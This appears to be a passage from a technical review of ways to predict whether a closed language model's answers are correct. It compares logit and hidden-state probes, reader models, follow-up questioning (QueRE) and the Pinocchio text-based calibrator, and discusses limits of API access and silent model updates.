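A user of GPT-6.1 Terra therefore has to choose between an answer with reasoning and an answer with token probabilities. Asking the question once in each mode doesn't solve this, because the probabilities apply only to the answer written without reasoning. The answer written with reasoning may be different and more likely to be right.

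OpenAI also withholds the reasoning itself. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 generation, users can request a summary, though some may first have to verify their organisation. They can also receive an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they can't read but can send back with a later request. The reply does include the number of reasoning tokens, which is a small clue to correctness, since the length of the reasoning was one of the visible features in Xi and colleagues' regression.

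LangChain, a library for building software on language models, documents a setting for Google's models that returns log-probabilities for the 1 to 20 most likely tokens at each step. Support can depend on the interface as well as the model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, and was told that the interface did not support them yet. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, so this may not apply to current ones, and each combination of model and interface may need checking.

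Hayes and colleagues group Anthropic's Claude with GPT-5 and Gemini as models that expose little of their internal signal, and add that recent models increasingly hide token probabilities. Someone building a calibrator for Claude should therefore plan to use only text, unless Anthropic's current documentation describes more access for the chosen model.

### Complete logits could replace the top hidden state

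Although the interface returns no hidden states, the model's token probabilities might reveal enough about the top layer's hidden state to substitute for it, because the model computes them from that state.

Let h be the top hidden state at one token, as it enters the model's output layer. The output layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It gives every token a score, called a logit:

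z = Wh.

The model then turns the logits into probabilities, giving token i probability e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ. The matrix has many more rows than columns (about 152,000 rows and 5,120 columns in Qwen3-14B).

Suppose that W has full column rank, which means that any change in h changes at least one logit. Then for every set of probe weights w there is a vector u such that Wᵀu = w, and

u·z = u·(Wh) = (Wᵀu)·h = w·h.

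A linear probe on the complete logits can therefore give the same scores as any linear probe on the top hidden state. The user doesn't need to know W, because training can find u from the logits and correctness labels, just as it would find w from the hidden states and labels. Training on logits might need more labels or stronger restrictions on the weights, since each answer would have 152,000 input numbers instead of 5,120.

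Log-probabilities would usually work as well as logits. Each token's log-probability is its logit minus ln Σⱼ e^zⱼ, which is the same for all tokens. This term cancels if the entries of u sum to zero, and a suitable u with this property normally exists because there are many more tokens than numbers in the hidden state.

If an interface returned the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, an outsider could match a probe on the top layer, but the interfaces described above return at most 20 log-probabilities.

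### Why the top 20 tokens are not enough

The following example shows what information is lost. Each hidden state has two numbers, and the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. The rows of W are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. The probe has weights w = (1, −1) and bias b = 0. The interface returns only the most likely token and its log-probability.

| | Answer with h = (1, 2) | Answer with h = (2, 1) |
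|---|---|---|
| Logits of A, B and C | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Most likely token | C | C |
| Log-probability of that token | −0.408 | −0.408 |
| Probe's sum, w·h | −1 | 1 |
| Probability of being correct, from the probe | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The user sees the same token and the same number for both answers, but the probe scores one as probably wrong and the other as probably right. No calibrator can distinguish them from that output alone. With all three logits, the weights u = (1, −1, 0) give 1 − 2 = −1 for the first answer and 2 − 1 = 1 for the second, which matches the probe. These weights sum to zero, so they give the same results on log-probabilities.

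Returning the two most likely tokens would distinguish these answers, because the second token is B in one case and A in the other. This works only because the example is so small. Twenty log-probabilities give 19 independent differences between logits, and each difference is one linear equation in h. A hidden state with 5,120 numbers can therefore change in at least 5,101 independent directions without affecting any of these differences. The user also learns which 20 tokens were most likely and the total probability of the others, but this narrows the possibilities only slightly.

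Collecting log-probabilities from the whole answer doesn't solve the problem, because each position has its own hidden state. A linear probe on logits also needs values for the same tokens every time, but the 20 tokens change from one answer to the next, so most of those values would usually be missing.

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, ran into this limit with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. They could train predictors on the hidden states and complete logits of open-weight Llama models. For the two closed models, they had to approximate the complete logits with a long vector that held only the few probabilities OpenAI returned. A linear predictor trained on these vectors had the following AUROC:

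| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (CodeContests) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.564 | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.546 | 0.527 |

All four results are close to chance. They fit the argument but don't prove that complete logits would have done better, since outsiders can't run that comparison on these models.

A few token probabilities can still be useful if the user chooses the question well. P(True), for example, needs the probabilities of only two tokens, and both will normally be among the top 20.

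### Middle layers and hidden reasoning

Even complete logits would replace only the top layer, and researchers have often found the best results in lower layers. Later layers can remove information that doesn't help to choose the next word. Suppose a middle layer contains a number that is 1 when the model recalled a fact firmly and −1 when it was guessing, and a later layer sets that number to 0 in both cases. If the top layer's hidden states are then identical, so are the logits, and no calculation on the logits can recover the difference.

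An outsider with complete logits would have access only to the top layer, as Kapoor and colleagues' frozen network did, and would probably have the same weakness on free-form answers.

For reasoning models, the interface also omits some of the most useful positions. Xi and colleagues' probe reads the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, just before the final answer. OpenAI provides token probabilities only for the visible message, and the models in the table return none when they reason. An outsider can't reconstruct the text the model had processed before answering, because the summary leaves out most of the reasoning.

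### Reasons for withholding internals

One reason developers withhold hidden states is to protect the model's design. Sam and colleagues note that researchers in 2024 inferred proprietary details of closed models from outputs such as complete logits, and that providers then restricted those outputs. A developer that limits token probabilities for this reason has even more reason to withhold hidden states, because the top hidden state contains everything that determines the logits. Hidden states might also help a competitor train a model to imitate the original, since they are much more detailed than text.

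OpenAI had only recently made token probabilities available for GPT-3.5 when Ulmer and colleagues wrote their paper. Ulmer and colleagues warned that developers might remove them again for security reasons, and gave this as one argument for calibrators that read only text. OpenAI's guides for its newest models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, now list log-probabilities as unsupported, without giving a reason.

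OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which uses the older models o3 and o4-mini as examples, says OpenAI hides the raw reasoning and provides summaries for safety reasons. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises companies that run the open-weight gpt-oss models not to show the raw reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the company's instructions to the model.

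The concern about disclosure extends to hidden states, while harmful content is mainly a concern with readable text. For example, probes on Gemma's hidden states recovered the numbers in Sun and colleagues' addition problems. Probes could likewise recover parts of a company's confidential instructions, or of reasoning the developer chose to hide.

The amount of data is a weaker reason. At two bytes per number, the hidden states from all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B take about 0.4 megabytes per token, or 410 megabytes for 1,000 tokens, which would be impractical to send with every reply. But a linear probe needs only one hidden state, which takes about 10 kilobytes, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain why developers send none.

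### Changes to the model under the same name

A calibrator predicts the mistakes of one version of a model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep that version for as long as they like, but the developer of a closed model decides when to replace it and may give the new version the same name.

OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" refers by design to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's changelog lists updates to it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a calibrator trained on its answers could be out of date within two months. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

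Models with more specific names can change too. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised users who work with images to rerun their evaluations. A calibrator trained on answers to image questions from those three days would have learned from mistakes that the models may no longer make.

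OpenAI announced all of these changes, but a silent change would be harder to notice. Ulmer and colleagues could name the exact version of GPT-3.5 they used, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the default version of that model as "gpt-6-astra". Users can't tell versions apart by an undated name, although such a name doesn't mean that the model changes. OpenAI's replies used to include another clue, a code called the system fingerprint that identifies the configuration the model runs in. OpenAI has now deprecated this field, which means developers should no longer rely on it.

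The features a calibrator uses can also disappear without warning. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that requests for GPT-5.2's token probabilities had started failing in the past few days. Another user couldn't reproduce the exact failure, but found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error for any request for two or more top tokens. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 now returned 20 tokens, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. This looks more like a fault than a decision by OpenAI, but a calibrator that depended on those probabilities would have stopped working either way.

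An improvement to the model can make a calibrator less accurate. Suppose a calibrator is accurate for a model that gets 60 percent of questions right, and an update raises this to 80 percent. If correct and incorrect answers otherwise look the same to the calibrator as before, the log-odds of every score are now too low by

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.98.

An answer that scores 0.5 now has a 0.73 probability of being correct. Platt scaling can fix this, but only if the user notices the change and labels some new answers. A jump this large is easy to detect, but measuring accuracy to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,000 graded answers. Accuracy can also stay the same while the model makes different mistakes, for example if it gets better at mathematics and worse at history, so the user should check the AUROC as well.

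Users can look for signs that the model has changed. Sam and colleagues asked models a fixed set of follow-up questions, such as whether their answer was correct, and trained classifiers on the probability of a "yes". The classifiers could tell models apart, and the researchers suggest using them to detect a provider that secretly serves a smaller model than advertised. The same check might reveal an update, although a small change to one model is probably harder to detect than a switch to another.

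This problem would remain even with access to hidden states, since further training can change them too. A developer that shared hidden states would also have to tell users exactly which version of the model produced them.

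## Calibrators that read text or another model's hidden states

Someone without access to a closed model's hidden states can still train an external calibrator for it using other inputs. Researchers have tried the text of the question and answer, the closed model's replies to extra questions, and another model's hidden states or token probabilities.

An open-weight model that reads a closed model's answer has access only to the text, so its hidden states contain no further information about the closed model. They can still help predict whether the answer is correct, because they also reflect what the open-weight model learned in training, which may be enough to detect errors in the answer.

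### A reader model's hidden states

In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed training a calibrator on the hidden states of an open-weight model, here called the reader model. The closed model answers a set of questions, and a grader marks the answers. The researcher then feeds each question and answer to the reader model, saves its hidden states and trains the calibrator on them. The reader model's hidden states, too, may hold information about correctness that its output scores leave out.

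They compared three calibrators, all random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The white-box calibrator uses the target model's own hidden states and token probabilities. The grey-box calibrator uses only the target's token probabilities. The black-box calibrator uses hidden states and token probabilities from the reader model. For question answering and translation, the hidden states come from the middle layer, at the last tokens of the question and the answer. With a LLaMA model, this gives 2 × 4,096 numbers, plus 20 summaries of the token probabilities. To limit overfitting, they kept only the 300 hidden-state numbers that best predicted the labels.

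Liu and colleagues used three open-weight models as targets and treated them as closed in the black-box test. The table gives the AUROC. CoQA tests reading comprehension.

| Target and reader | Input to the calibrator | TriviaQA | CoQA | Translation | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, read by LLaMA2-7B | Own hidden states | 0.882 | 0.762 | 0.855 | 0.833 |
| | Own token probabilities | 0.866 | 0.737 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
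| | Reader's hidden states | 0.879 | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.765 |
| LLaMA2-7B, read by Gemma-7B | Own hidden states | 0.897 | 0.807 | 0.779 | 0.719 |
| | Own token probabilities | 0.811 | 0.667 | 0.724 | 0.698 |
| | Reader's hidden states | 0.925 | 0.848 | 0.792 | 0.732 |
| LLaMA3-8B, read by Gemma-7B | Own hidden states | 0.874 | 0.769 | 0.745 | 0.830 |
| | Own token probabilities | 0.861 | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.793 |
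| | Reader's hidden states | 0.843 | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.766 |

The average AUROC over all twelve combinations of target and task is 0.813 with the target's own hidden states and 0.800 with the reader's. The reader's hidden states give a higher AUROC for LLaMA2-7B, by 0.024, but a lower one for Gemma-7B, by 0.022, and for LLaMA3-8B, by 0.041. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma-7B can judge LLaMA2-7B's answers better than LLaMA2-7B itself can because Gemma-7B has better knowledge.

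The LLaMA3-8B result is probably the best guide to closed models, since an outsider's reader model will usually be weaker than the model it judges. The loss could be larger than 0.041, because the gap between a small reader and a leading closed model is much wider than any gap in this experiment. A larger reader should help, since larger readers gave better predictions when Liu and colleagues varied the reader and kept the target fixed.

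For LLaMA3-8B, the target's token probabilities also worked better as input than the reader's hidden states on three of the four tasks. Access to token probabilities may therefore be more useful to an outsider than a reader model, although OpenAI's newest models no longer return them.

The calibrator was no more sensitive to a change of task with a reader's hidden states than with the target's. When Liu and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on CoQA, or the reverse, the AUROC fell by 0.028 on average with either model's hidden states. After recalibration, the average ECE on question answering and translation was also similar, at 0.091 with the reader's hidden states and 0.086 with the target's.

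One of their examples of a confident error shows that these figures depend on the answer key. Asked who had a number one hit in the 1970s with "Billy, Don't Be a Hero", LLaMA2-7B answered Paper Lace. The grader marked this wrong because the reference answer is Bo Donaldson and the Heywoods. The white-box calibrator scored the answer 0.83 and the black-box calibrator scored it 0.72. These high scores were arguably right, because both groups had a number one hit with the song, Paper Lace in Britain and Bo Donaldson in the United States.

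### A surrogate's token probabilities

An open-weight model can also provide confidence scores for a closed model's answers without any training. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) used a Llama 2 model's token probabilities to score answers from GPT-4, which did not return token probabilities at the time. These scores were better than GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of 12 question sets, and combining the two gave even better results.

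Their main measure was the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers a user accepts, starting with the highest scores. The area averaged 0.805 for GPT-4's stated confidence and 0.846 for the combination. These figures are not comparable with AUROCs, because a random score would have an area equal to the model's accuracy, about 0.74 here, instead of 0.5.

A surrogate's probabilities reflect what the surrogate would write. If GPT-4 correctly names an obscure person whom Llama 2 has no information about, Llama 2 gives the name a low probability, so the right answer gets a low score. A wrong answer gets a high score if both models have learned the same false claim.

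Hayes and colleagues tried something similar with repeated samples. They drew five answers to each question from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, and used how often these matched the target model's answer to predict whether that answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.466 on 1,376 answers, slightly worse than chance. However, they counted answers as matching only if the text was identical after clean-up, so two correct solutions in different words would not match. The questions were also hard, so the small model may seldom have found the right answer. For these reasons, the result is weak evidence about short factual questions.

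### The text of the question and answer

In the BlenderBot study, a fine-tuned BERT predicted correctness from text about as well as a calibrator that read hidden states. Ulmer and colleagues developed this approach into a method called APRICOT, fine-tuning DeBERTaV3, a later relative of BERT, on about 12,000 questions and answers per dataset.

APRICOT's main departure is in what the calibrator learns to predict. Instead of marking each answer 1 or 0, the researchers group similar questions and use the target model's accuracy in the group:

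1. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, so that questions with similar meanings have similar vectors.
2. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds groups of at least three similar questions. The researcher doesn't need to choose the number of groups.
3. Every answer in a group gets the same target, t = (correct answers in the group) / (answers in the group).
4. The calibrator reads a question and answer and outputs p, and training reduces (p − t)².

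Suppose a group contains four questions about capital cities and the model answers three correctly. All four answers get the target 0.75, including the wrong one. This target is less noisy than a single right-or-wrong label. Repeated sampling also reduces noise, but it averages over attempts at one question rather than over different questions. The group targets don't directly show the calibrator which answer was wrong, but it can still learn from the wording of answers if that wording differs between easy and hard groups.

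Ulmer and colleagues tested APRICOT on the open-weight model Vicuna-7B and on GPT-3.5. They also trained a version on ordinary correctness labels. The last row of the table gives the Brier score of a constant guess equal to the model's accuracy.

| | Vicuna, TriviaQA | Vicuna, CoQA | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 58% | 44% | 85% | 55% |
| AUROC: stated confidence (percent) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
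| AUROC: token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| AUROC: text, trained on labels | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| AUROC: text, trained on group accuracy | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| ECE: text, trained on labels | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ECE: text, trained on group accuracy | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Brier: text, trained on group accuracy | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Brier: constant guess | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

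APRICOT ranks answers better than the target's own token probabilities do in all four columns. It is weakest for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where its Brier score is barely better than the constant guess's. GPT-3.5 was right 85 percent of the time there, so the calibrator had relatively few wrong answers to learn from.

Training on group accuracy gave a lower ECE than training on labels, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. When training on labels, Ulmer and colleagues weighted the loss so that right and wrong answers counted equally overall. This makes the scores too low for a model that is usually right, such as GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. The weighting can't explain much of the gap for GPT-3.5 on CoQA, where the model was right 55 percent of the time.

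A calibrator that read only the question also performed fairly well. Adding the answer to its input improved the results, and adding the model's written reasoning improved them further. That last gain is hard to get with a closed reasoning model whose developer withholds most of the reasoning.

The study doesn't show how much APRICOT loses by not using hidden states. Vicuna's hidden states were available, but Ulmer and colleagues didn't train a probe on them for comparison.

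### Replies to follow-up questions

A closed model's replies to further questions depend on its own internal computation, so they can carry information that a reader model cannot obtain from the answer. Sam and colleagues built a calibrator called QueRE on this idea. After the target model answers, they ask it about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" GPT-4 wrote 40 of them. Each reply gives one feature,

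zⱼ = P("yes" | question, answer, follow-up question j),

where P compares only the tokens "yes" and "no". QueRE also uses the model's confidence before and after it sees its own answer. A linear classifier learns from labelled answers how much weight to give each feature. This extends P(True), which asks one such question and needs no training.

Adding unrelated sentences instead of follow-up questions also produced probabilities that helped predict correctness, though generally less well.

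Sam and colleagues report that QueRE often matches or beats predictors that use the target's hidden states. The table gives the AUROC on two sets of open-ended questions, NQ and SQuAD. The third column shows the results from using only the question about the model's confidence after it has answered.

| Target and questions | Hidden-state probe | One confidence question | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|
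| LLaMA3-8B, NQ | 0.652 | 0.850 | 0.948 |
| LLaMA3-70B, NQ | 0.712 | 0.798 | 0.953 |
| LLaMA3-8B, SQuAD | 0.699 | 0.793 | 0.949 |
| LLaMA3-70B, SQuAD | 0.707 | 0.782 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, NQ | – | 0.669 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o-mini, NQ | – | 0.678 | 0.678 |
| GPT-3.5, SQuAD | – | 0.539 | 0.690 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SQuAD | – | 0.590 | 0.711 |

The hidden-state probes in this comparison were weak. Xi and colleagues' probe reached 0.826 on a similar set of questions, though with a different model. A short calculation also shows that LLaMA's hidden states held more information than these probes found. If h is the top hidden state just before the model replies to a follow-up question, then

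P("yes") = σ((w_yes − w_no)·h),

where w_yes and w_no are the rows of the output layer for the two tokens. The reply is therefore itself a linear probe on a hidden state, with weights that nobody trained for the purpose. For LLaMA3-8B on NQ, this untrained probe reached 0.850 and the trained one, which read a different position, reached 0.652. Someone with full access could ask the same follow-up questions, read the hidden states after each one, and expect to do at least as well as QueRE, given enough labels. QueRE's lead is thus evidence that follow-up questions are useful, but not that hidden states are dispensable.

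The study covers five datasets of questions with a fixed set of possible answers and three LLaMA models, and the probe had the higher AUROC in 9 of the 15 combinations. Its largest lead was on DHate, a hate speech dataset, where it scored between 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.79 to 0.86 for QueRE. A perfect score is suspicious because a model that gives nearly every message the same verdict is right on one class of message and wrong on the other, so a probe can predict correctness just by telling the two classes apart.

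The last four rows of the table matter most for closed models. QueRE's AUROC is around 0.95 for most of the LLaMA results but only about 0.7 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. On NQ, the other 50 or so features added almost nothing to the single confidence question, and measures of agreement between repeated samples did slightly better than QueRE. On reasoning tasks, QueRE beat every alternative tested, with AUROCs of 0.775 and 0.732 on school mathematics and 0.680 and 0.792 on programming. The study doesn't explain the drop from LLaMA to GPT, but the drop is a reason not to use results on open models to predict performance on closed ones.

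QueRE's features mean the same thing for every model, which gives it a practical advantage over hidden states. A classifier trained on LLaMA3-8B's replies predicted LLaMA3-70B's correctness on SQuAD with an AUROC of 0.830. A hidden-state probe can't transfer between these two models because their hidden states differ in size.

If the interface doesn't return token probabilities, the user can ask each follow-up question k times and use the share of "yes" replies. This share has a standard error of √(z(1 − z)/k), where z is the model's probability of replying "yes". For z = 0.5 and k = 10, the standard error is 0.16. Sam and colleagues found that the approximation lowered AUROC by less than 2 points in a test with GPT-3.5. They drew the samples from probabilities that OpenAI had already returned, so they didn't pay for each one. Without those probabilities, asking 50 questions ten times each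 takes 500 extra replies for every answer.

The questions add a modest amount of computation when token probabilities are available. For LLaMA3-8B on SQuAD, the full set of questions took 0.89 seconds per answer, compared with 2.44 seconds for semantic entropy. Using only five to ten questions took 0.17 seconds and still gave an AUROC of about 0.9.

### Pinocchio

Pinocchio, which Hayes and colleagues released in 2026, is the text-based calibrator tested most extensively on current closed models. It is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images. Its input contains the names of the benchmark and the target model, the first 1,500 characters of the question, the first 800 characters of the answer and any image. The input ends with the yes-or-no question about correctness that Kapoor and colleagues used, but Pinocchio judges answers written by a different model.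 Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters changed less than 1 percent of the parameters and took two to three hours on four GPUs.

The training set contains 32,419 answers from seven models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. Strong models get most questions on popular benchmarks right, which leaves few errors to train on. Hayes and colleagues therefore favoured benchmarks on which strong models score between 20 and 80 percent, and included many questions about images, where errors are more common. They counted refusals and empty replies as wrong answers, which probably raises the AUROC somewhat.

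A program graded 15 of the 20 benchmarks, and GPT-5-mini graded the other five. An audit found problems in only 18 of 12,972 labels.

The main comparison uses 1,953 answers to questions that were not in the training set.

| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge, untrained | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
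| Stated confidence and answer length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio separates correct answers from incorrect ones far better than the other methods, but its raw scores are not especially well calibrated. Stated confidence has a much lower ECE after recalibration, so Pinocchio's scores also need recalibration before a user can read them as probabilities.

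This comparison seems to cover only the three less capable models. Hayes and colleagues break it down by model for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, whose answers account for nearly all of the 1,953. For the four stronger models, they report AUROCs of 0.852 to 0.862 and ECEs of 0.129 to 0.141, but the only alternative they tested on those answers was length.

### The benchmark as a clue

Accuracy in the test set ranges from 17 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, to 88 percent on MMMU, which tests college subjects with images. A predictor can therefore get a high AUROC just by recognising which benchmark a question comes from.

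Suppose a lookup table scores every answer with the accuracy of its benchmark, such as 0.17 for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.88 for MMMU. It uses no information about individual questions or answers. Calculated from the published counts for each benchmark, its AUROC is about 0.75 and its Brier score is about 0.20. These results slightly overstate its performance, because the accuracies come from the same answers that it scores.

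The lookup table's 0.75 beats every baseline in the main comparison (the best scores 0.649). Pinocchio was given the benchmark's name and the baselines were not, so its lead of 0.21 over the best baseline overstates how much better it judges answers. Its lead over the lookup table, 0.863 to 0.75, is a fairer measure and is still substantial.

When Hayes and colleagues removed the names of the benchmark and the target model, the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model's name lowered it to 0.850, so the benchmark's name seems to matter more. Even without the name, a calibrator can often recognise a benchmark from its style, since a coloured-grid puzzle looks nothing like a chemistry question. The AUROC of 0.813 therefore still partly depends on recognising the benchmark.

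Within single benchmarks, the AUROC averages 0.793, but it varies a great deal.

| Benchmark | Answers correct | Pinocchio's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed reasoning) | 64% | 0.958 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 40% | 0.944 |
| OmniMath (olympiad mathematics) | 28% | 0.871 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 21% | 0.773 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text | 17% | 0.766 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71% | 0.653 |
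| MMMU (college subjects with images) | 88% | 0.630 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with images | 19% | 0.557 |

The average is more useful to someone whose questions are all of one kind. Each row is based on only about 60 to 120 answers, so small differences between benchmarks mean little. In another analysis in the same paper, the figure for the text part of Humanity's Last Exam is 0.616 instead of 0.766.

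On Humanity's Last Exam, Pinocchio gave more than half of the rare correct answers a score below 0.2. On GPQA and two other specialist benchmarks, it gave about a fifth of the wrong answers a score above 0.8. A calibrator with 8 billion parameters probably can't check a graduate-level argument, so it has to rely on how difficult the question looks and how the answer is written.

### Whether Pinocchio judges the answer

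Hayes and colleagues tested whether Pinocchio does more than estimate a question's difficulty. They took 397 questions that some of the training models got right and others got wrong, and compared Pinocchio's scores for right and wrong answers to the same question. Pinocchio ranked the right answers higher with an AUROC of 0.726. The lookup table would get an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives all answers to a question the same score.

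A calibrator could still get an AUROC above 0.5 here without judging the answer, by giving higher scores to stronger models. In a test for this, answers were swapped between models while the model names stayed in place. The scores predicted whether the new answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.705. This rules out the name as the main clue, though an answer's writing style could still reveal which model wrote it.

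Other tests changed the text. Deleting the question but keeping the benchmark's name lowered the AUROC only to 0.805. Hayes and colleagues take this as evidence that Pinocchio bases its predictions on the answer, but the benchmark's name alone gives about 0.75. Cutting answers to 200 characters lowered the AUROC to 0.790, and allowing 1,600 characters instead of 800 raised it slightly, to 0.869. Adding or removing phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" changed it by less than 0.02, so Pinocchio can't rely much on explicit hedging, unlike the BlenderBot calibrators.

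A text-only version of the calibrator with 0.8 billion parameters did as well as the version with 8 billion. More training data helped, although 5,000 answers were enough to reach 96 percent of the AUROC from the full set. A small network that read the calibrator's own hidden states did slightly better than the calibrator's usual yes-or-no output, reaching 0.878 on a validation set compared with 0.859. People without access to the answering model's hidden states can still use this method, because the calibrator is an open-weight model.

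### Models and subjects that are new to the calibrator

Pinocchio also ranks answers from models that were not used in its training. The Generalized Correctness Model had already shown such transfer on exam questions. Across 13 unseen models from eight organisations, Pinocchio's mean AUROC was 0.814. Its AUROC was 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Pinocchio was trained.

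The training data had to include answers from weaker models for this to work. With answers from only the four strongest models, the mean AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. The four strongest models supplied about 19,500 answers, so a lack of data doesn't explain the 0.649. Weaker models probably make different kinds of mistakes from stronger ones, and many of the unseen models were weak.

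The scores transfer less well to new models when used as probabilities. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on four unseen open-weight models, before and after recalibration with 100 labelled answers from each model.

| Target model | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
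| Gemma-2-9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |
| All four | 0.810 | 0.259 | 0.076 | 0.058 |

Before recalibration, the scores differ from the models' accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average, probably because Pinocchio learned its probabilities from stronger models and so overestimates the accuracy of these four. For GPT-6 Astra and the other unseen closed models, Hayes and colleagues report only the AUROC, so a user has to label some answers to learn how far off the probabilities are.

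The calibrator has more trouble with new subjects than with new models. When the researchers left out five benchmarks at a time, the AUROC on those five was 0.875, almost the same as the 0.877 on the rest. But each group of five was a mixture, so the calibrator usually still trained on something similar. It could learn from MathVision, for example, while MathVerse was left out. When they left out whole subject areas, ranking got worse and the ECE rose to 0.271. Platt scaling on about 100 labels lowered the ECE to 0.050 but could not restore the ranking.

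### The missing comparison with hidden states

Outsiders can compare Pinocchio with a hidden-state calibrator only on open-weight models. Hayes and colleagues ran one such model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, themselves on 700 questions from seven benchmarks. They tested several scores based on its token probabilities, and the best had an AUROC of 0.521, compared with 0.811 for Pinocchio. They did not train a probe on LLaMA's hidden states, so the comparison with a hidden-state calibrator has yet to be made.

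Pinocchio's AUROC of 0.811 may also partly reflect differences in difficulty between benchmarks. LLaMA's accuracy on the seven benchmarks ranged from 2 to 53 percent, and predicting correctness from those accuracies alone would give an AUROC of 0.81. Pinocchio did not have LLaMA's accuracies, and its average AUROC within the seven benchmarks was 0.745, so it was doing more than recognising the benchmark. But the sampling methods it beat had no information about the benchmark. One of them did better than Pinocchio on both OmniMath (0.876 against 0.783) and SimpleQA (0.827 against 0.791), although LLaMA got only six OmniMath questions and two SimpleQA questions right, so neither difference is reliable.

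The best available estimates of what a user loses without access to a model's hidden states come from smaller open models. In Liu and colleagues' study, using a reader model instead lowered the score by 0.013 on average. Ashuach and colleagues compared hidden states at the end of the question, and using the target's own instead of another model's raised the score by at most 0.021. Neither study tested a reasoning model, where a probe can use the hidden state at the end of reasoning that an outsider can't access.

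### Access, cost and performance

Only the first two rows of the table below report AUROCs for the same target models and questions, so the table does not rank the methods. The other studies used different models, questions and grading rules, and each of these can change the AUROC by more than the choice of method does. Pinocchio's 0.863 comes from a mixture of easy and hard benchmarks, while most of the other figures come from one dataset at a time. Its average within benchmarks, 0.793, is more comparable to those figures. QueRE's range covers only the two GPT models.

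| Input to the calibrator | Access to the target model | Cost per answer | Labelled answers | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own hidden states (Liu and colleagues) | Hidden states and token probabilities | One pass through the target, or almost nothing if saved while it answers | A training set for each task | 0.719 to 0.897 |
| Reader model's hidden states (Liu and colleagues) | Text | One pass through a 7-billion-parameter model | A training set for each task | 0.700 to 0.925 |
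| Surrogate's token probabilities (Shrivastava and colleagues) | Text | One pass through the surrogate | None | Main results use another measure |
| Question and answer (Ulmer and colleagues) | Text | One pass through a small model | About 12,000 per dataset | 0.72 to 0.83 |
| Replies to follow-up questions (Sam and colleagues) | Text, plus token probabilities or many samples | About 50 short requests, or several hundred with sampling | A training set for each task | 0.541 to 0.821 |
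| Question, answer and names of the benchmark and model (Hayes and colleagues) | Text | One pass, about 0.1 seconds | 32,419 for the released calibrator, and about 100 to recalibrate it | 0.863 pooled, 0.793 within benchmarks, 0.814 on unseen models |

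## What the developer of a closed model could provide

The developer of a closed model has access to its hidden states, which outsiders lack. It could use them to score how likely each answer is to be correct, or let outside evaluators use them. It could also train the model to state its confidence more accurately. If the developer does none of this, customers can switch to an open-weight model.

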